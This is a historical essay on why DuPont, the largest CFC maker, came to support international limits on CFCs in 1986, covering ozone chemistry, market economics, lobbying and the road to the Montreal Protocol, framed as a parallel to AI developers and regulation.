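# DuPont's 1986 reversal on CFC regulation and what would lead a leading AI developer to back binding rules

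## CFCs, the ozone layer and the companies that made them

In September 1986 the American chemical company DuPont announced that it would support an international agreement to limit emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the compounds that cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont made more CFCs than any other firm, and for most of the previous twelve years it had urged governments to hold off on further regulation until the science was firmer. A year later, in Montreal, governments adopted a treaty to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century. Scholars dispute both parts of the common account, that DuPont already had a finished substitute in 1986 and that its switch produced the treaty. The episode raises the questions of why the leading firm in an industry would come to support binding rules (legal requirements with penalties) on its own product, and how much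 difference its support makes. People now ask the same questions about the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

### What CFCs are and what people used them for

A typical CFC molecule has one or two carbon atoms with chlorine and fluorine attached, and no hydrogen. Its bonds are strong, and almost nothing at ground level breaks them. CFCs therefore do not burn or corrode metal, and they are close to non-toxic. They are also cheap to make. Few other chemicals had all these properties. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), manufacturers adopted CFCs partly because the alternatives for early refrigerators were either flammable or dangerously toxic.

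General Motors discovered CFCs, though newspapers in the 1980s often credited DuPont with inventing them. The two companies set up a joint firm, Kinetic Chemicals, which began making CFC-12 under the trademark Freon in December 1930, according to the reference publisher Salem Press. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) reports that world production of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from 544 tonnes in 1934 to 812,522 tonnes in 1974.

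CFCs were also used outside refrigeration. Companies used them as the propellant in spray cans of deodorant and paint. Foam makers used them to blow bubbles into plastic for insulation and fast-food boxes. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with a third compound, CFC-113. The journalist Linden (1993) wrote in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* that this market was "exploding" in the mid-1980s.

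UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) shows that aerosols fell from 58% of CFC-12 sales in 1976 to 29% in 1986, after the United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC sprays. In 1986, refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for half of the 398,363 tonnes sold, and foams for about 15%. Refrigeration's share of all CFCs was lower, about 45% according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Du Pont Does `The Right Thing' For the Ozone* (1990), presumably because CFC-113 was used mostly for cleaning and much of the CFC-11 for foam.

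This shift mattered for regulation because shoppers could give up spray cans more easily than refrigerators. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that American manufacturers built 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, all of which used CFCs. The chemical was so cheap that mechanics recharging a car's air conditioner released the leftover gas into the air.

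### How chlorine destroys ozone

Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they stay there. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount how the British scientist James Lovelock measured trace amounts of CFCs in the early 1970s and worked out that nearly everything ever released, around a billion pounds, was still in the air. Winds slowly mix the gas upward into the stratosphere, where a thin concentration of ozone (O₃) absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. At that height the ultraviolet is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland set out in 1974 what the loose chlorine would then do. The basic cycle has two reactions:

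Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, made when sunlight splits an oxygen or ozone molecule. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free to react again. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2O₂, which turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen and uses up a free oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone.

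Chlorine is thus a catalyst, which is why such small amounts of it matter. The same atom repeats the cycle until it reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a compound that does not destroy ozone. A 1988 issue of the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported that each CFC molecule destroys thousands of ozone molecules over a life of 50 to 200 years.

Direct evidence came from Antarctica, where British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone, the "ozone hole", in 1985. On September 16, 1987, a research plane flew south from Chile into the hole. Chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level while ozone fell sharply, according to the trade magazine C&EN (1988), which cited data from James Anderson at Harvard. This is roughly the pattern the cycle would produce. But the loss was faster than chemists had expected, and many suspected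 that further reactions, on the surfaces of cloud particles, were speeding it up.

A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. DuPont's own September 1986 statement listed the possible results as more non-melanoma skin cancer and damage to some crops and marine life.

Adding hydrogen to a CFC molecule produces a possible substitute, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). HCFCs are less stable, so most of the gas breaks down before it can reach the stratosphere. Food-packaging firms that switched to one in 1988 expected to cut their product's potential to deplete ozone by 95%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. A hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) contains no chlorine, so it cannot drive the cycle that destroys ozone, although it does warm the climate. Chemists in 1986 still called the most common HCFC "CFC-22", which can confuse readers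 of older documents.

### The producers

A few large chemical companies dominated CFC production. The United States had five producers in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. DuPont was the largest and Allied-Signal the second largest. The European firms named in Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) include Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France, Montedison in Italy and Kali-Chemie in West Germany. Japan made roughly 10% of the world's CFCs in 1986, according to Auffhammer and colleagues.

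These firms mostly did not compete in each other's home markets. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants close to their big customers. The US government's later quotas show how little crossed the border. The American arms of ICI, Hoechst, Kali-Chemie and Sumitomo together hold about 2% of the CFC-11 consumption allowances listed in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

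The same regulations give the best figure for DuPont's share of American output. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave production quotas to the firms that had made CFCs in 1986, the treaty's baseline year. In eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, DuPont's quotas for the five main CFCs add up to 165.6 million kilograms out of 328.8 million, or 50%. Allied-Signal has 25%, Elf Atochem 16% and LaRoche 9%. The list names four producers and the newspaper counted five, probably because plants had changed hands by 1995, when the EPA issued this version. Other estimates are similar. Maxwell and Briscoe give DuPont more than half of US capacity in the mid-1970s, and The Christian Science Monitor wrote in 1990 that it made half of the CFCs used in the country.

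DuPont's share of world output is less certain. Producers reported their figures through a confidential system that released only totals, so outsiders had to estimate. Maxwell and Briscoe put DuPont at nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, published in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News in December 1986, put it at 20% to 25% of production. The Los Angeles Times reported about one-fourth of supply in April 1988.

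This number hardly changes in over a decade, which is a little odd because, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont and the other US producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market to the American aerosol ban. Either DuPont made up its part of that loss elsewhere, or the later estimates partly repeat the earlier one. A range of 20% to 25% seems safest for 1986.

### How much DuPont depended on CFCs

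CFCs were a small part of a large company. DuPont had bought the oil company Conoco in 1981, which made it, as The Pop History Dig puts it, "a major oil company and a major chemical company." The Los Angeles Times valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in March 1988, and the campaign report *Du Pont* quotes the director of the company's Freon division as putting it at $3 billion worldwide. If DuPont's share of that money matched its share of the tonnage, about a quarter, its CFC sales were around $700 million a year. Its total sales in 1989 were $35.2 billion, so CFCs probably brought in about 2% of its revenue. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years, but the true share would have to be several times larger before the company looked dependent on CFCs.

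The profit share is harder to determine. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFC-11 and CFC-12 as only marginally profitable from the late 1970s on. The collapse of aerosol demand had left American producers with too many plants, DuPont had to give large customers steep discounts, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. CFC-113, used as a solvent, was more profitable.

James Wilbur, a Wall Street analyst, gave a more favorable account to The Christian Science Monitor in August 1988, saying that DuPont's profits from CFCs had been 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. These accounts can both be right, because a 50% rise from a thin margin is still small, and 1987 was the year of the treaty, when buyers already expected shortages. Demand was also growing. Auffhammer and colleagues calculate that world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987, and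 Linden puts the growth in output at roughly 7%. So in 1986 DuPont had a growing product with poor margins on most of its volume.

### Why nobody wanted to go first

If one CFC maker had stopped production in 1985 out of conscience, its customers would have bought from a competitor with idle plants, and nearly as much CFC would have gone into the air. The firm would have lost the business, while everyone on earth would have shared whatever small benefit there was. This is a collective action problem, in which all the members of a group would be better off if they all acted, but each bears the full cost of its own action and gets only a small share of the benefit.

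A binding limit on all producers stops rivals from picking up the customers a company loses when it cuts output. It also makes the product scarce, which raises prices. After the treaty, the EPA estimated that the forced cuts could add $7.2 billion to CFC makers' profits and urged the government to take back the windfall, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. No single company could have raised prices like this by cutting its own output while its competitors had spare capacity.

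Governments faced a similar problem, because a country that banned CFCs on its own would pay for the conversion while other countries' emissions kept thinning the ozone above it. It might also lose export sales to foreign firms. DuPont argued in its 1986 statement that only cooperation among countries would work, because the problem was global and controls raised questions of trade and fairness.

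Following the economist Scott Barrett, Sunstein finds that Americans stood to lose so much from ozone depletion, mainly through skin cancer, that the cuts in the Montreal Protocol would have been worth making even if no other country had joined. Sunstein therefore argues that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. In a prisoner's dilemma, which economists often use to model such cases, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

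The economist Mancur Olson had described the general case in the 1960s. In a small group whose members differ in size, a large member may get so much of the shared benefit that it gains even by paying the whole cost itself. If a clean-up costs 20 and is worth 100 to the group, a member who receives 30 of that 100 gains 10 by paying for all of it, and the smaller members can benefit without paying. If ten members share the 100 equally, each receives only 10, so none will pay 20 alone.

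On Sunstein's figures, the United States fits this description. DuPont also fits it, but only if the shared benefit was mainly the price rise that a limit would bring producers, rather than the ozone layer itself. With half of American output, DuPont could have expected roughly half of the EPA's $7.2 billion, or $3.6 billion, if the government let the firms keep it. A gain that large could justify lobbying for a limit even if Allied-Signal did nothing. This does not show that DuPont's managers made this calculation in 1986, and the EPA published its estimate only after the treaty.

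The people who would pay the higher prices had little reason to oppose regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, call this sort of case "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler. In such cases the regulated firms gain from a rule while everyone else bears a small share of the cost, and the rule tends to last because the firms lobby for it.

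A dominant firm is a producer, like DuPont, large enough that its choices change prices, policy or its rivals' choices. Tipping is a change by one or a few actors that makes it worthwhile for others to follow. Suppose a company that makes half of a country's refrigerant announces that it will stop production in ten years. Refrigerator makers cannot be sure that the remaining suppliers will make up the lost supply, so they start designing for a substitute. The smaller producers then see their market shrinking, and they do better by moving to the substitute too.

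Something like this may have happened in 1988, when Allied-Signal and Pennwalt said they would leave the CFC business after DuPont said it would. But alarming new measurements of ozone loss had come out that March and could have prompted all three announcements. And Joseph McGuire of the Air Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute told The Christian Science Monitor that he expected other companies to keep making CFCs and replace the lost supply.

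## From 1974 to 1985: resistance to regulation and a halted search for substitutes

### The 1974 hypothesis and the industry's reply

CFC makers began studying what happened to their product in the air before anyone connected it with ozone. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) traces this work to an invitation DuPont sent to other producers in 1972. The first results looked reassuring. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976), a talk printed in the trade magazine *Perfumer and Flavorist*, DuPont research chemist Richard Ward reported that CFCs had no effect on smog. He said that strong ultraviolet light could break them apart high in the stratosphere, but that early in 1974 researchers expected the freed chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans.

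In June 1974 Molina and Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a different answer in Nature. They proposed the catalytic cycle, which meant that ozone loss would grow as CFCs built up. They relied on Lovelock's measurements, some laboratory chemistry and their own calculations. Nobody had observed any ozone loss, and scientists had to use computer models of the atmosphere to estimate how large it might become.

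The companies responded by funding research and asking for time. According to Ward, they put over $1.5 million into atmospheric science in 1975 through their trade association and expected to spend more than $5 million over three years. Meanwhile, DuPont told Congress and regulators they could safely wait two or three years for the results, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. A company spokesman also warned of the cost of acting too soon, estimating that industries involved with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

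In arguing for waiting, Ward estimated that if the hypothesis was right and governments waited until 1978 to regulate, the delay would deplete the ozone layer by at most an extra 0.5%, counting all CFC use worldwide. The loss would peak in the mid-1980s, and the ozone layer would then recover. American spray cans alone would account for just over 0.1%. Since the ozone layer is naturally thinner toward the equator, Ward compared this to moving about eight miles south.

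This is a reasonable argument for one short delay, but it assumes that governments would act in 1978 if the science held up. Repeated short delays add up to a long one, and DuPont was still asking for more time in the early 1980s. The long life of CFCs made delay riskier, because even in Ward's calculation the worst damage came years after governments had acted.

Ward also wanted the government to bear the burden of proof. The industry supported federal bills that required a finding of probable harm before any restriction, and it opposed bans by individual states, arguing that a national "or even an international approach" would be better. So DuPont had said it preferred international rules ten years before its 1986 announcement, although no government was close to proposing any in 1976.

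### What DuPont promised

On June 30, 1975, DuPont said in a New York Times advertisement that if reputable evidence showed that some fluorocarbons (the trade's usual name for CFCs) caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." The campaign report *Du Pont* reprints the line. Maxwell and Briscoe use a slightly different version from Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975), in which DuPont would stop if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The magazine's version is broader because it also covers environmental damage.

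DuPont did not name anyone outside the company in either version who would decide whether the evidence was good enough. It also did not say how much ozone loss would count or set a deadline for stopping. The phrase "offending compounds" left it free to drop one CFC and keep selling another.

The pledge's biggest gap was that it did not specify what kind of evidence would count. If a strong theory and a model forecast were enough, DuPont might have had to act by 1979, when the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16.5% loss of ozone. If the loss had to be measured, the company could wait much longer, because ozone varies so much naturally that a small decline would be hard to detect, as Ward had explained in 1976. DuPont seems to have required a measured loss. *Du Pont* quotes it as saying in 1979 that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected" and that all the figures came from uncertain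 projections. Under that standard, the pledge could take effect only after the damage was large enough to stand out from natural variation, when decades of emissions would already be in the air.

It is also unclear how seriously the company's leaders took the hypothesis. *Du Pont* quotes DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, as calling it "a load of rubbish" in a trade magazine about two weeks after the advertisement. The report is hostile to the company, and the remark doesn't fit well with what else is known about Shapiro. Maxwell and Briscoe describe him as a lawyer who thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. Under Shapiro, DuPont helped Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its own trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. DuPont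 was willing to support regulation of the industry in general while opposing rules aimed at one of its own products.

The public pledge still had some force, because critics could hold DuPont to it, as a group of senators did in 1988.

### How the United States banned CFC sprays

Spray cans were an obvious first target because they were the largest use of CFCs, were the easiest to give up, and released all of their gas straight into the air. In 1975, a federal task force recommended that the government restrict CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels on them.

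Companies that sold aerosol sprays began abandoning CFCs before the federal government acted. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them as propellants. Other big consumer brands followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) recalled in BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer* that shoppers turned sharply away from the sprays and sales of CFCs for aerosols "just plummeted."

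Federal agencies proposed a phaseout in October 1976, sixteen months after the Johnson Wax announcement, and the ban took effect in October 1978, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Between those dates, the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted an NRDC petition to ban CFCs in products such as household cleaners, as Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* reported at the time. The same article contrasted the agencies' actions with the academy's more cautious 1976 report. The agencies therefore acted without a clear instruction from the scientists they had consulted.

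Consumer pressure probably explains part of the decline in CFC aerosols, since much of the market had gone before the ban. The prospect of a ban may also have contributed. Johnson Wax made its decision while states were debating bans and a federal task force was discussing one, and a company that expects a ban has a good reason to leave early and take the credit. The ban also stopped the remaining sellers from winning back customers with a cheaper CFC product once the public lost interest.

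DuPont lost business because the market and the regulators moved so quickly. It had been testing replacement propellants, but could not start selling one in time. A spokesman complained that the government's schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products." Customers switched to propellants and pumps sold by other firms. A rule could create a market for substitutes, but DuPont would profit only if it had one ready to sell.

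### Why Europe did not follow

Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in sprays at about the same time as the United States (Ferguson, Muir and Young, 1990, *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement*). Most of Western Europe did not. In March 1980 the Council of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told member states to stop adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut their use in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level. Producers with idle plants could still make more, because the cap applied only to capacity.

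Doubts about the science were one reason for this caution. The European Commission (1980) reviewed the evidence that June and noted that the models' results varied a good deal with the values assumed for air movement in the atmosphere. It also cited a British report on other human emissions, including carbon dioxide and gases from fertilizer, which seemed to slow ozone loss appreciably. By 1981 the Commission wanted to keep the 1980 measures, collect better data and work with industry to reduce emissions from uses other than sprays (European Commission, 1981).

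The American ban on CFCs in sprays also gave DuPont a strong commercial reason to oppose further unilateral regulation, in which one country restricts its own firms but not their foreign rivals. ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays while the American producers lost market share.

### The first search for substitutes

DuPont started looking for CFC replacements in the mid-1970s. Ward described the search as "a contingency plan" in case credible evidence forced restrictions, and gave spray propellants priority. A replacement had to be safe to breathe, better for the environment, and effective in the product. DuPont also had to be able to make it in bulk at a reasonable cost from available materials.

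The chemists worked mainly on compounds with hydrogen in them. What breaks these down early is hydroxyl (OH), a short-lived and very reactive fragment of a water molecule found in the lower atmosphere. It cannot attack CFC-11 or CFC-12, but it can pull a hydrogen atom off a compound that has one. Writing X for either chlorine or fluorine, the reaction is:

CX₃H + OH → CX₃ + H₂O

The rest of the molecule then breaks down near the ground. DuPont began with two such compounds, now called HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, because their toxicity results were good and they were potentially available, though HCFC-142b was flammable. By mid-1976 the company had made trial versions of all the major spray products with these propellants and was testing their shelf life. Ward still saw no good reason for customers to switch.

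DuPont spent much more on the search for substitutes than the whole industry spent on atmospheric research. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on substitutes at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. That is at least fourteen times the $3 million to $5 million that Maxwell and Briscoe say the industry, including DuPont, contributed to studying the ozone hypothesis. The $70 million figure comes only from the trade press, but even half that amount would be more than a token effort.

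Accounts differ somewhat on what DuPont's spending on substitute research produced. Maxwell and Briscoe write that by the late 1970s its scientists had identified a number of replacements, all of which proved too toxic or too costly. In its 1986 statement, DuPont described the findings it had published in 1980 more favorably, saying that several compounds met its environmental safety criteria and had the right physical properties for some uses of CFCs, though not all. Both accounts may be true if compounds that met those requirements proved too expensive or failed later toxicity tests. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production and could have replaced CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners, but manufacturers would have had to redesign the equipment.

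Price was the main obstacle to the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report a later projection that they would sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because of their price. Refrigerator makers could have absorbed the extra cost, but they had no reason to pay it or redesign their compressors while the old refrigerant was cheap and legal.

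### The 1980 proposal and the founding of the Alliance

After acting on aerosol sprays, the EPA turned to other uses of CFCs. On April 15, 1980, Barbara Blum, the agency's deputy administrator, told an international meeting that the United States would propose holding CFC production at its 1979 level. In *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980), Blum put that level at about 551 million pounds a year, somewhat under 30% of world production in 1977. In October the EPA published its plans and said it leaned toward marketable permits, according to *Ozone depletion revisited*, an article in the magazine Regulation. Under such a system, which was then untested, the government issues permits for a fixed total amount and lets companies buy and sell them.

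*Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that a cap would cost the economy $275 million if users started conserving CFCs early in the decade, and up to $342 million if they adjusted slowly. Some makers of foam packaging might close, with up to 2,000 layoffs. Higher prices would also shift up to twelve times the cap's cost, or roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, from the industries that used CFCs and their customers to other parts of the economy.

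Who received that money would depend on how the EPA distributed the permits. If the EPA had given them to producers for free, DuPont could have sold the same amount of CFC at a higher price. If it had auctioned them, the Treasury could have taken most of the gain. DuPont fought the proposal, which suggests that the prospect of higher prices was not enough to win its support in 1980. The recent loss of market share to Europe probably mattered, since the cap would have applied only in the United States. DuPont also thought the science was weak.

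In 1980 DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and the firms that bought from them. *Du Pont* describes it as DuPont's own initiative, while Maxwell and Briscoe mention other major companies as founders too. The users had the most to lose from a cap and greatly outnumbered the producers. They included small businesses that could write to their representatives in Congress. In July 1981 Congress held hearings on protecting small businesses from possible CFC rules.

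Many in the Alliance expected research to disprove the theory of ozone depletion. According to AIP (the American Institute of Physics), Kevin Fay, who later directed the Alliance, admitted at a congressional hearing in 1995 that "in 1980 we believed that rigorous scientific analysis would eventually disprove" the theory.

For a few years this seemed possible. The academy's forecasts of the eventual ozone loss, if emissions stayed level, fell from 16.5% in its 1979 report to between 2% and 4% in its reports of the early 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), which the industry's research panel submitted to a United Nations committee, cited ground measurements that showed slight increases in total ozone.

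The forecasts changed because chemists kept remeasuring reaction speeds and finding reactions that the models had left out. In 1976, for example, they discovered the importance of chlorine nitrate, which forms when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide (ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂). Chlorine destroys no ozone while it is bound in this compound. The discovery delayed the academy's first report. Forecasts that could change this much in three or four years gave little reason for confidence in either direction, but the industry treated the low ones as good news.

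The politics had also changed. Doniger recalled that the Carter administration's last act on CFCs was a finding that their remaining uses also threatened the ozone layer, which required the EPA to restrict them further. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration had little interest in extending the rules. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the industry no longer needed the Alliance, because the press and the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone.

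### Why the search stopped

DuPont withdrew funding from its substitutes program in the early 1980s. *Du Pont* ties the decision directly to Reagan taking office, while the company blamed the market. The two explanations overlap. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if a rule made CFCs scarce or illegal. The value of the research therefore depended on how likely such a rule was.

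Suppose finishing a substitute costs 100, and it will earn 300 if the government restricts CFCs and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of restrictions is 50%, the expected return is 150 and the project is worth finishing. If the chance falls to 20%, the expected return is 60 and the company should stop, even though the substitute's chemistry and price haven't changed. DuPont gave a similar explanation in 1986, when it wrote that neither the marketplace nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives to commercialize the alternatives.

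The timing also suggests that DuPont's search for substitutes depended on the threat of regulation. The company began the program when governments were threatening to act and withdrew the money as the threat faded. Two DuPont researchers, Bivens and Minor, write in *Fluoroethers and Other Next-Generation Fluids* (1997) that some people in industry, universities and government "quietly began reconsideration of CFC alternatives" after new international talks in 1985. Falkner dates the revival of DuPont's own program to 1986. A technical dead end alone would not easily explain why the company returned to the problem within about five years.

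This test is hard to interpret because the science and the politics changed at the same times. Forecasts of ozone loss were falling when DuPont stopped its search for substitutes, and worrying evidence was arriving when it resumed, so a company that followed only the science would have behaved in much the same way. Maxwell and Briscoe mention both the state of the science and the political change as reasons for the cut. Neither is a complete explanation, but weaker prospects of regulation do seem sufficient to explain why a profit-seeking company would stop.

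 DuPont was also partly responsible for the missing incentive, because it had lobbied against the rules that would have created it.

Halting the search for substitutes left DuPont exposed if CFCs proved harmful. In 1976 Ward had told the spray industry that "no one is well served by waiting until the last minute" to plan for contingencies. DuPont's pledge to stop production still stood in the early 1980s, but the company was no longer funding the research that would have made the pledge easier to keep.

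### The Vienna Convention and the ozone hole

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held the first international meeting on ozone depletion in March 1977, and governments began negotiating a treaty in 1982. By 1984 they had split into two camps. The Toronto Group, which included Canada, the United States and the Nordic countries that had restricted sprays, wanted a worldwide ban on most CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a limit on CFC production capacity.

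Each side asked the rest of the world to adopt the rule it already had. A spray ban would have cost American companies little because they had already lost the spray market, but ICI and Atochem would have had to give theirs up. European producers had partly idle plants, so a limit on capacity would have cost them little. Each side could also point to a real flaw in the other's plan. A spray ban would not limit growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and a limit on capacity would allow emissions to rise for years.

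Governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, and the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which they adopted in March 1985, contained none. The papers that accompanied it to the US Senate (Reagan Library, 2024) describe a treaty for cooperation in research and the exchange of information, which could also serve as a framework for later protocols if governments came to think that common regulations were necessary. The delegates in Vienna agreed to keep negotiating on a protocol.

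Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling steeply every southern spring since the 1970s. The loss was so large that the team had first suspected a faulty instrument and held back the results. Satellite data then confirmed the loss and showed that the thinning covered an area about the size of the continental United States.

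The standard models had predicted only a slow decline over many decades. They omitted, among other things, chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. One of these reactions involves chlorine nitrate, which had seemed so reassuring in 1976. In the extreme cold over Antarctica, it reacts with hydrogen chloride on the particles and releases chlorine in a form that sunlight quickly splits into atoms.

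In 1985, scientists still disagreed over whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's case for waiting had depended on any ozone loss being gradual, which would leave time to finish the research before much harm was done. But over Antarctica, a severe loss had developed in about ten years, while DuPont and the regulators were still waiting for better science.

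## 1986: what DuPont announced and why

### The lawsuit that set a deadline

Much of the pressure on American CFC makers in 1986 came from the EPA's 1980 finding that their product threatened the ozone layer. The Clean Air Act required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to affect the ozone layer in a way that endangered the public. The Reagan administration left the finding in place but wrote no rules. On November 27, 1984, NRDC sued, arguing that the EPA had to regulate because it had already found the danger.

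The State Department followed the case because it affected the treaty talks. In *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation of Ozone-depleting Substances*, Colson (1987) attached a July 1986 memo in which a colleague, Deborah Kennedy, described what happened next. The Alliance joined the suit as a defendant in March 1985 to have a place in any settlement talks. That December the EPA and NRDC agreed on a timetable, and a federal judge approved it on May 17, 1986. The EPA had until May 1, 1987, to propose rules or explain why it needed none, and until November 1, 1987, to finalize its decision. The Alliance stayed neutral. Kennedy guessed that it did not want to concede that the schedule left enough time for a sound decision.

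The order allowed the EPA to study the evidence and decide not to regulate. NRDC could then challenge that decision in an appeals court, which would overturn it only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which judges give agencies a lot of room. In the summer of 1986, the industry knew when the EPA would decide but not what it would decide. By June 1987, Colson thought a decision not to regulate would fail even under this standard, because the official record by then described a large risk.

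The court later moved the two deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988. The EPA met the first by proposing to freeze and then halve American CFC emissions, according to *EPA to cut US CFC production to protect ozone in stratosphere*, a news report in Science.

### The workshops and DuPont's internal review

Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, described the agency's plan in EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986). The EPA would hold workshops at home, help UNEP run two more for other governments, and assess the risks. It would then make a "coupled" decision on a treaty and domestic rules. Thomas also wanted the rules to be technology-forcing where possible, meaning strict enough to push companies to develop products they did not yet sell.

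The UNEP workshops met in Rome in late May and in Leesburg, Virginia, from September 8 to 12. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop on the Control of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986), the delegates came to exchange views, not to negotiate. James Hammitt of RAND compared the cost of early and late controls that led to the same total emissions. Early controls cost less if serious ozone loss was likely, but more if it was unlikely. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute tested two approaches, roughly those the two camps had proposed before Vienna: caps on production and capacity, and limits on sprays and foams. He found that neither would do enough to hold down chlorine in the long run.

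David Doniger of NRDC told the Leesburg meeting that companies that used CFCs had the most to lose from future limits, so they should want someone to start work on substitutes right away. In the discussion, participants pointed out that health and safety rules slowed the introduction of any new chemical, and that higher CFC prices might help pay for the work on substitutes.

DuPont was reviewing the science at the same time. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, ran models like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization assessment, but assumed that CFC production would grow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that nearly every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should not rise any further. Senior management agreed, according to a 1989 Harvard Business School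 case by Forest Reinhardt that Maxwell and Briscoe cite.

EPA officials were meanwhile saying in public that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. The gap between holding production level and cutting it by 85% comes from the long life of CFCs. Let S be the amount of CFC in the air, E the yearly emissions and L the average lifetime of a molecule. Each year the amount in the air changes by:

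E − S/L

To hold S steady, E has to fall to S/L, the amount that breaks down in a year. The EPA's figure implies that S/L was then about 15% of E. If emissions stayed at their 1986 level, S would keep growing until breakdown matched emissions, at about 1/0.15, or 6.7 times the 1986 amount. After one lifetime, or about a century, it would be more than four times the 1986 amount. So a freeze would slow the buildup of chlorine a great deal compared with continued growth in emissions, but wouldn't stop it for generations.

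### What the Alliance and DuPont said in September

The Alliance announced its change of policy first. Its chairman, Richard Barnett, was an executive at York International, which bought CFCs for the air conditioners it made. Barnett explained in the EPA Journal that the Alliance now supported a negotiated global limit on how fast production capacity could grow for "fully halogenated" CFCs, the ones with no hydrogen. It also backed voluntary conservation and more research on substitutes.

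This limit was very mild, since it let factories expand, only more slowly, and did not cap their output. The European Community had told its members in 1980 to stop adding capacity for the two main CFCs, so on paper the Alliance was asking for less than European producers already faced. Barnett wrote that the Alliance saw no actual risk from current CFC use, but that large future increases would be unacceptable to future generations.

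Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont waited for the Alliance's announcement before making its own. On September 26 Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, sent a circular letter with a position statement. DuPont wrote that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" while research continued, and that it supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention to do so. This went further than the Alliance's announcement, because a limit on emissions restrains what companies make and sell.

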